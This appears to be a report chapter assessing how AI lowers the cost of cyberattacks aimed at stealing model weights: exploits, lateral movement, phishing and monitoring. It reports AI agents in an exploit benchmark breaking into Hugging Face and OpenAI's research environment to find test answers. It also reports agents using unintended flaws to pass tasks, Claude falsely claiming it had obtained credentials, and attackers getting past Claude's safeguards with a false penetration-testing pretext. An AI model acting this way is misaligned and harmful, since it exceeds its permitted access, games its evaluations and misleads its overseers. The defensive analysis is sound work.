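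It is unclear how much of the recent rise in discovered flaws is due to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted serious flaws at 21 large organisations and found 142% more in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to run it, so the rise may be due to the funding as much as the model's ability. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer library that other AI tools had already searched. In exploit writing, by contrast, Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. So AI had already made flaws cheaper to find, and the 2026 models extended this to writing exploits, the part that had depended most on experts.

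Some ExploitGym results are also relevant to finding flaws. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, but 69 of these did not count toward its official score because it used a flaw other than the one supplied. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw in 90 tasks. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw close to the supplied one, but occasionally it gave up on that flaw and searched the program for another. Some of these may be flaws in old software versions that the model had learned about in training, rather than new discoveries.

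Criminals have also begun to use AI to find flaws. In May 2026 Google disclosed that a criminal group had used an AI model to find an unknown logic error and planned to exploit it against many victims at once. Google worked with the software's maker and stopped the attack, The Next Web reports. But the number of unknown flaws (zero-days) that attackers exploit has generally grown much more slowly than the number discovered. Google's threat intelligence group counted an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 8 in 2025, while the number of flaws that companies and researchers disclosed each month doubled between January and August (Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026)).

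### After the patch comes out

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on machines that haven't been updated. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an n-day. In the past, defenders usually had weeks to install a patch before attacks began. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

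In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI shortens that time. They gave models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly twelve hours. Firefox users received fixes a median of 19 days after they appeared in Mozilla's public code. The test covered only the engine, so an attacker targeting the real browser would have to get past further defences.

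The team then tested the models on Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Mythos Preview used 21 Windows kernel patches to build eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model Xiao and colleagues tested produced one. These exploits only help somebody who is already running code on the machine, but a weight thief often needs that second stage. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, which casts doubt on this common way of judging flaws.

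Rodriguez and colleagues priced a Google specialist at $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day. Xiao and colleagues say defenders used to count on attackers needing expert-weeks of work to turn a patch into an exploit. If that means two weeks, the human cost was around $20,000 and AI cut it roughly tenfold. This rough estimate covers only one stage of an attack. It leaves out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, which Xiao and colleagues say still take time. Irregular argues that the price of a successful break-in will keep falling as models need fewer tries or succeed more often, but its essay gives no dollar figures.

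Attackers outside laboratories are moving the same way. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI framework for analysing patches and generating exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Going by Google's monthly averages, attacks on flaws that were already public when they were attacked rose from about three a month in 2025 to between six and seven in 2026. Its analysts suggest that attackers may be finding it easier to use AI on patches and published reports. An attacker may not need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public fix was available.

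Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit software flaws vary a lot. One widely quoted tracker puts the average time to exploit below 20 hours, though Help Net Security warned that this figure might not be very relevant. Mandiant estimates under seven days for 2025, down from 63 in 2018. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its entry in the company's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 120 in 2025. These estimates use different samples and measure different intervals, so the downward trend is more reliable than any of the numbers. AI can't explain most of the fall in Mandiant's estimate, which happened before models could write many working exploits unaided.

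### Flaws in the software that runs models

A thief might steal weights by attacking the software that handles them. Training frameworks, serving programs (which load a model and answer requests) and the drivers for AI chips make up what RAND calls the machine-learning stack. RAND's researchers thought this stack was probably less secure than other infrastructure, because companies build it fast and on components that nobody has audited. They pointed to a steady stream of serious flaws in chip drivers and noted that no public program paid outsiders to report them.

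The numbers have since grown sharply. Google's analysts tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them from 2026. Of the 2026 flaws, 212 were in programs for serving models, such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM. In nearly a quarter of those 212, the program accepted requests without a login or let outsiders make it send requests on their behalf. Such flaws can let an attacker past the company's outer firewall and expose model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

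Almost anyone can use an interface without a login once they find it, whereas exploiting a memory error in a browser takes expensive skill. AI therefore helps attackers mainly by searching for these interfaces. So far attackers have used only a handful of the flaws in AI software, including one in LiteLLM that let them take over the host machine and steal access credentials. Such a program is reachable from outside only if it is set up carelessly, so a developer that keeps its serving machines off the open internet would lose less from these flaws than an average company.

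### Defenders with the same tools

Software makers can run the same models over their own code and fix what they find before anyone attacks. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck argues that AI currently gives defenders the larger advantage, and his figures support this. Of 1,061 publicly listed flaws that researchers found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to entries in the public register of flaws, and attackers had exploited one of those (Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication also stayed at about 200 in the first half of 2026, although companies were publishing many more flaws.

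Finding a flaw before attackers do helps defenders only if they install the fix, and the evidence on how quickly they do so is mixed. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025 among customers of the testing company Synack. But The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that, in Verizon's annual data breach report, which covers a broader group, the median time to finish installing patches rose from 32 days to 43. Synack's customers pay for regular testing and are probably quicker than most. A well-run AI developer should resemble them more than the average firm, but even 38 days is a long time when an exploit takes a few hours to write.

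Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, whoever found it. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups within a week. In October 2026 a single researcher using AI found a set of critical flaws, now known as PHP2Shell, in the programming language PHP. The analysis took about a week and would normally take a specialist team months. A cloud provider saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before the official patch came out.

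Irregular points out that attackers can put all their effort into the weakest spot, while defenders have to cover every spot. This applies to a company with thousands of exposed programs, but less to the few systems that hold weights, which a developer can reduce in number, search repeatedly for flaws and patch within hours.

### Whether private code is safer

Much of the software inside an AI company is private, but the Windows results show that hiding source code isn't enough when the attacker can get the compiled program. Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of 21 Windows patches without source code and 8 of 18 Firefox patches with it. These success rates are close, but the flaws were different, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how much source code helps.

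A company's internal services are harder to attack because outsiders have neither the source code nor the program. They can only send requests and study the replies. None of the three tests covers that case. ExploitGym supplied the source code, ExploitBench supplied the patch, and Xiao and colleagues supplied both versions of each program. Their success rates therefore probably overstate what AI can do against code outsiders have not seen.

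Private code also gives its owner an advantage. The company can have its own AI read all the code, then deploy fixes without publishing patches for attackers to study. Google's analysts note that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws this way, without registering them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had given it the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. But keeping code private doesn't remove its flaws. Outsiders have searched curl so often that little remains to find, and a private program that its owner has never searched may have far more flaws. Private code can also leak, as some of Microsoft's did when hackers stole it.

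A developer's internal tools depend on operating systems, browsers, encryption libraries and chip drivers that many other organisations also use, and AI has found many flaws in this kind of software. An attacker who can't study a company's own service can look for a way in through the shared software it depends on.

### Which scores look out of date

RAND's score for a single zero-day looks most out of date for lone professionals (OC2), who received a 2. PHP2Shell took one researcher with AI about a week, well under the several weeks RAND allows this class. A score of 3 or 4 seems more realistic against an average company. The amateurs' score of 1 is probably also too low, but the case is weaker because a Windows exploit cost about twice an amateur's entire $1,000 budget and the best models remain restricted. GLM-5.3 and its successors will gradually reduce both obstacles.

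For flaws with an available patch, RAND's score of 3 for amateurs now looks low, and 4 is more plausible. The young man in Addis Ababa roughly fits RAND's description of an amateur, and he broke into 14 companies with models that are now several generations old. Average companies still take weeks to install patches, so he would have plenty of targets. Lone professionals already scored 4 here, and faster exploit writing could raise that to 5. For reported flaws without a full patch, RAND's score of 2 for both classes may also be too low, because AI can now work from a description or even a rumour of a flaw.

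Zero-days at scale is harder to score. Ten-person criminal groups (OC3) scored 2, mainly because nobody expected such a group to hold a large stock of unknown flaws. Their $1 million budget would now buy a great deal of AI searching, and Z.ai alone has published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. But a group must still turn the flaws it finds into working exploits, and a stock of them loses value faster than it used to because defenders are searching the same popular programs and fixing what they find. Raising the score for criminal groups to 3 seems defensible, and the score for amateurs can stay at 1 for now.

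For machine-learning software, the scores for amateurs and lone professionals (1 and 2) look too low in attacks on an average company, because many of the recent flaws can be exploited without a login. The scores may still be right for a developer that isolates its serving machines. These results give no reason to change the scores for states, which could already pay for the experts that AI now replaces.

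## Moving through a network to reach the weights

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine, with the rights of the program or user they took over. At an AI company, that machine is often a laptop or a web server, while the weights are on storage servers or the servers that run the model for customers. To reach the weights, the attacker has to learn what is on the network, find credentials that other machines accept, and gain administrator rights where an ordinary account can't open the weight files.

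A company's mistakes can shorten an attacker's path to the weights. An administrator may have set up a server so that any employee can read its contents, or a researcher may have saved a checkpoint on a machine outside the protected store. RAND's list of routes includes both misconfigurations and extra copies with weaker protection.

Moving through a network is almost all skilled labour, so AI ought to make it much cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues' cost survey can't confirm this, because it uses a seven-stage model with no separate stage for lateral movement. RAND's 2024 scores show how much room each class of attacker had to improve against an average company.

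| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding access from a first foothold | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Once inside a network, criminal groups and states already succeeded at expanding their access more than 80% of the time, so AI could raise only the scores of amateurs and lone professionals. Criminal groups may score a 5 partly because RAND puts them in the same class as insiders, who start with some access. Amateurs do better with exposed credentials, probably because someone who finds a leaked key can often just use it.

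The scores for misconfiguration vary little between types of attacker. A state operation with a thousand people gets a 3, the same as a criminal gang, presumably because skill doesn't help if the company hasn't misconfigured anything. AI can search for mistakes more thoroughly, but the attack still depends on the company having made one.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", to test whether an AI agent can carry out a long attack from beginning to end. The network has about 20 machines across four subnets, or partly separate sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover the initial break-in.

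AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated network with industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck there before it reached the industrial part.

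On a chain this long, small gains in reliability have large effects. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, which they are not, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would finish about one attempt in thirty. A model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish three attempts in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six in ten.

AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Twenty hours of a specialist's time would cost about $5,000 at the salary Rodriguez and colleagues used. This comparison makes the models look better than they were, because none of these four finished the attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and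 then stalled, ending about as far along as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model from seven months earlier. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

AISI measures the speed of progress with a larger set of narrow tasks that each test a skill such as attacking a website. It estimates how long a human expert would take on the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which means roughly sixfold growth a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster one.

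A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 (summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The study used a 50% success rate and tests with ten professional experts, so its rough agreement with AISI's estimate is some reassurance. However, both estimates describe isolated skills, and AISI's tasks have become too easy for the newest models. Only six of the AISI tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

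GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The Straits Times reports that during these attacks the model got into protected services, opened alternative connections to move through networks, and coordinated work across several machines. It refused none of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's nine out of ten came from a different set of scenarios, so the two results don't show how far behind GLM-5.3 is.

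AISI's simulated networks lacked live defenders and the defensive software that real companies often run, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. The Straits Times gives no information about defenders or alarms in Irregular's scenarios. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested agents against some defenses. The agents could alter malicious code to get past the protection on a machine, but they struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, their results varied a lot from run to run, and they left warning signals.

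### A randomised trial with 157 people

The simulated networks test what a model can do alone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models help people. AISI commissioned the trial, and RAND ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants worked on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half of them, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI.

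Three of the challenges were complete attack chains, and the estimated gains in completion from AI were generally not statistically significant at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so any effect of AI on them would have been hard to detect. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants.

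An 18-point effect would be large if it were real, and the trial may have been too small to confirm it. If half the participants were novices (an assumption), each group would have had about 39 novices, and chance alone could produce gaps of around 20 points in either direction. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models of 2025 gave novices no help, but much better evidence that those models could not enable them to complete a difficult attack.

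The results on speed are just as uncertain. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the AI group would include slower people, and the true speedup for novices would be larger than 2.2 times.

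AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some basic skills and the motivation to keep going. This is less useful for reaching weights, because the later steps are harder. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

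The trial tested people who used AI as a chatbot, which is now an outdated way of working. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

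Most of the difference probably comes from the 2026 models being better and the agent no longer needing a person to understand its advice and carry it out. Sperisen and colleagues had no control group and no new participants, so they showed what the tool can do but not how many novices would succeed with it. They expect that anyone who can install Claude Code could solve the same challenges. They also saw one model continue work that a different model had started, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may therefore make the next one cheaper. The challenges had no active defenders, which they argue future tests need.

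### Spies and criminals using AI inside networks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

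Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Inside the networks, it collected credentials, tried them on other systems, and worked out which systems each one opened. The human operators approved the move from exploring a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to move further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. If people would otherwise have done Claude's share, the labour per target fell by a factor of five to ten.

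These savings probably mattered mainly because they let GTG-1002 attack more companies at once. RAND already gave state attackers a 5 for expanding access, so the group could presumably have broken into the same companies without AI. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to spend time checking its results. Anthropic estimated the 80 to 90% figure partly from the volume and speed of requests, and it could see only the group's use of Claude.

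Few attackers have used AI this way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts their activity by MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques that Murray and colleagues also used. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

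Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique distinguished the riskiest users so clearly. Part of this gap may come from the scoring system itself, which Anthropic designed and which counts the kind of harm requested. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help inside live networks.

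The 6.5% figure doesn't show that AI is bad at lateral movement. Many criminals may never get far enough into a network to need it, and those who do may use other tools. The sample also includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic had enough detail to classify, and it ends just before Mythos Preview appeared. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, yet scored 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the software the group built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage after another without waiting for instructions.

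The young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies needed nothing that elaborate. The security firm OALABS Research, which obtained his working directory, found that the models had even checked whether his access worked. Uren calls the attacks partially automated and thinks an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer could now do as much. But Uren's account covers exposed services at many companies, which is a different problem from crossing one well-separated internal network to reach a particular file.

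### The breach of Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows what AI agents can do in a real company's network without human direction. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them solve the tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model, which did most of the work. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards its public models have.

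The agents started with exposed credentials, including those of 14 Hugging Face users, which one agent found in a public dataset on 10 July and shared with the others. Over the next three days, the agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, and to take full control of at least one underlying machine. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of machines that software manages together) and started a program with special privileges in another. They went from running code on a single server to this level of access in less than 13 hours.

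The agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, several cloud environments, its code repositories and its internal messaging service. They downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer records they read were the contents of five datasets and technical data about search queries. Hugging Face hosts many models, but the agents were looking for test answers, so the breach doesn't show whether they could have copied private weights.

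METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (METR, 2026). Redwood Research adds that OpenAI's experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents. Sharing made the attack cheaper, because once one agent had found a working credential or technique, the others could reuse it. Human teams can share findings too, but few attackers could have 700 people attack one company for a weekend.

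Narrow permissions did stop one of the agents. It had obtained a Hugging Face server's credentials, but these let it read information about that server only. Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Network boundaries were less effective where they let in anyone with the right credential. Agents used the stolen VPN credentials to get around the network protections on Hugging Face's code repositories and copy more data.

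ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring flagged the attack, but too late to prevent the damage. Art Gilliland, chief executive of the identity security company Delinea, told ITPro that the agents ran unchecked for a full weekend. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

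On 19 July, the same kind of agents also gained administrator control of a cloud cluster in OpenAI's research environment, though this did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. They obtained access tokens for the services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage its cloud accounts. RAND lists research environments among five settings where a company may keep weights, so this part of the incident is closer to weight theft than the Hugging Face breach is. The agents had an advantage over an outside attacker because OpenAI had set them to work inside that environment.

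### Separated networks and alarms at an AI developer

RAND's scores for amateurs and lone professionals attacking an average company now look too low on all three routes. For expanding access, 3 for amateurs and 4 for lone professionals seem more realistic, because Claude Code cheaply solved challenges that people had struggled with for hours. For exposed credentials, both scores could rise to 4, because much of the work is finding leaked keys and testing what they open, which agents did quickly in both GTG-1002's campaign and the Hugging Face breach. For misconfiguration, both could rise to 3 but probably no higher, since even the strongest states scored 3.

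A leading AI developer's network should be harder to move through than an average company's because the developer can separate the systems that hold weights from the rest. Separation alone is no guarantee, since Mythos Preview crossed the four subnets of "The Last Ones" in most of its later attempts. How much it helps depends on what an attacker needs to cross. If a stolen password is enough, an AI agent can search for passwords and try them all night. If the login also requires a physical key that an employee carries, or if the account can read only one server, finding more passwords doesn't help much. If there is no connection, as RAND recommends for stored weights at SL5, the attacker needs a person or a device on the other side.

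Alarms could greatly lower the success rates in the tests. This table assumes that each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" has some chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on in time. The chances are invented, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. The last column multiplies the chance of going unnoticed by Mythos Preview's best completion rate, six in ten.

| Chance of an effective alarm at each step | Chance of going unnoticed for all 32 steps | Chance of finishing the attack |
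|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

Even a modest alarm rate would stop most attempts, because a long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. The first alarm would probably lead the company to change its passwords and look for the intruder, which would make later attempts harder. Without that response, an attacker with a 12% chance of success per attempt would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

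Attacks by current models seem fairly easy to detect, a judgment the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made in March 2026, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports. This is somewhat at odds with Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that their 2025 model did best on exercises in staying hidden, though those exercises tested the skill in isolation. Models may also be easy to detect partly because nothing penalizes them for setting off alerts, and a careful operator could tell them to work slowly and quietly. That would give up some of the speed that makes AI attractive to attackers, but a state that can wait a year might accept the delay.

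Monitoring helps only if staff act on its alerts. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in the research environment on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline but resumed cyber tests two days later. Staff responded much faster to the alert of 19 July, and by the early hours of 20 July they had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Slow responses matter more when an attacker can go from one server to several clusters in 13 hours, because a team that reviews its alerts the next morning could find that the attacker has already reached the most important systems.

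A developer can also use AI to search its own network for weaknesses before an attacker does. AISI tried this on a staging copy of its research platform, using several frontier models and a team of its staff. In two weeks they found and fixed several real problems, including a cloud misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users (AISI's account of the exercise). Searching for misconfigurations with AI may help defenders more than attackers, because the company can give its models full access to its settings, while an intruder sees only what a stolen account can reach. Once the company fixes a mistake, attackers can't exploit it, even with more skill or better AI.

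## Phishing and other deception of staff

An attacker who can't find a usable software flaw can try to trick an employee into giving them access. The usual method is phishing, where a message that appears to come from someone trustworthy asks the recipient to open a link, enter a password or run a file. Vishing (voice phishing) uses a phone call instead.

In a targeted campaign, the attacker first researches the employee's job, projects and colleagues, and the services the company uses. The attacker then needs a pretext, an invented reason for the request that fits the employee's normal work. If the employee hesitates or asks a question, the attacker has to keep the conversation going. Finally, the attacker uses what the employee gave away, often a password or control of a laptop, to move further through the network.

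Before language models, someone fluent in the employee's language had to spend time on the research, the writing and the conversation. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports that researching four targets by hand took an average of 23 minutes each, and writing each email took another 10. The study's automated tool did both for about four cents.

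Conversation takes the most labour when the attacker has to build trust slowly. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, many of them trafficked into the work. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and chatting with them. The study also included a week-long test in which 22 participants each texted with a human and an AI, believing that both were people. The AI got 46% of them (about ten people) to comply with a request, and the human got 18% (about four). The sample is tiny and romance is very different from office work, but the result suggests that AI can take over the patient chatting that makes long deceptions expensive.

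Nevo and colleagues scored social engineering 3 for amateurs, 4 for lone professionals and 5 for criminal groups and both classes of state attacker. AI can't raise the scores of the last three, because 5 is the maximum, but it can let them approach more people, in more languages, with better-researched messages.

### How often people click

Heiding and colleagues ran the best-known early trial. They recruited 101 people at and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

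The gap between the spam and the other three groups is too wide to be chance. The tie between AI and experts is weaker evidence, because with 25 people per group each rate could be off by about 20 points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. People who have signed up for marketing emails are probably more likely to click than an engineer who guards a valuable system.

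In a much larger trial, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). For staff with information about them online, small open-weight models searched that information, wrote a profile and composed an email. For 100 others, a senior researcher with phishing expertise did the same by hand, with five minutes per person for research and two for writing.

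| Type of email | Emails sent | Clicks per email delivered | Work per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% | One template for all |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% | One template for all |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.4% | About 3 cents |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 24.2% | 7 minutes |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the AI's personalised emails, counting emails that never arrived. The human expert's click rate was more than twice the AI's, but each click took the expert about half an hour of work. The AI's emails cost about 30 cents per click.

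Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but part of that increase arose because most of the generic emails went to staff with nothing about them online. Among staff who did have public information online, about 5 to 7% clicked on generic emails, so AI personalisation made comparable people one and a half to two times as likely to click.

The trial probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. The university had warned its staff a week before the first email, and the researchers used models small enough to run on their own hardware. They also had the university exempt their emails from its spam filter, but this seems to have helped little, since they report that the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attacks.

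Staff with the most public information clicked least, at about 6%, compared with 12 to 13% for the others. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased it and lost the concrete details. This matters for AI companies, whose researchers often have long public records of papers and talks. The protection may not last, since Czybik and colleagues got better profiles from ChatGPT in a small side test.

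The accuracy of the details in a phishing email seems to matter more than the number of details. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans to judge AI-written phishing emails about their own jobs, using details they had supplied. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each step up raised the odds that a participant would choose to click by 28%, roughly doubling them from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake and only stated what they would do, so the study is better evidence of which details work than of how many people would fall for such emails.

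AI can also help detect these emails. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false alarm rate could be above 10%, which would be too high for a company that receives thousands of emails a day.

### Phone calls and copied voices

Phone fraud used to need a human caller for each victim. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) replaced the caller with a bot that links a language model to commercial services for telephony, speech recognition and speech synthesis. The bot phoned 240 people who were playing employees with access to sensitive information at an invented company. It got the information from 52% of them. The rate was 77% among people told nothing about the risk and 33% among those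 given the strongest warning. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

The participants had nothing to lose by giving away an invented secret, so the rates would probably be lower among real employees. The cost should differ less in a real attack, and it's low enough that an attacker could call everyone in a department. Even people who knew what to look out for gave away the secret a third of the time.

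Listeners are poor at spotting synthetic speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people heard the first 10 to 15 seconds of scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. The test did not use cloned voices, which imitate a particular person. A clone is less likely to fool a listener who knows that person well, but a help-desk worker at a large company may never have spoken to the executive who seems to be calling.

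Google Cloud describes attackers who clone executives' voices from keynotes and earnings calls and use the clones to pressure help desks. It also reports that voice phishing (vishing) played a part in 23% of the cloud-related incidents in its 2026 review, which includes calls by people as well as by AI. Live calls are harder for automatic defences to stop than emails because there is no message to scan beforehand. In 2025, callers compromised dozens of organisations by persuading employees to hand over credentials and authorise an attacker-controlled copy of a legitimate program, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026).

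### Persuading donors and deceiving staff

The strongest evidence on how persuasive AI has become is about honest, or at least open, persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. On political questions, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours.

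In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to get people to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

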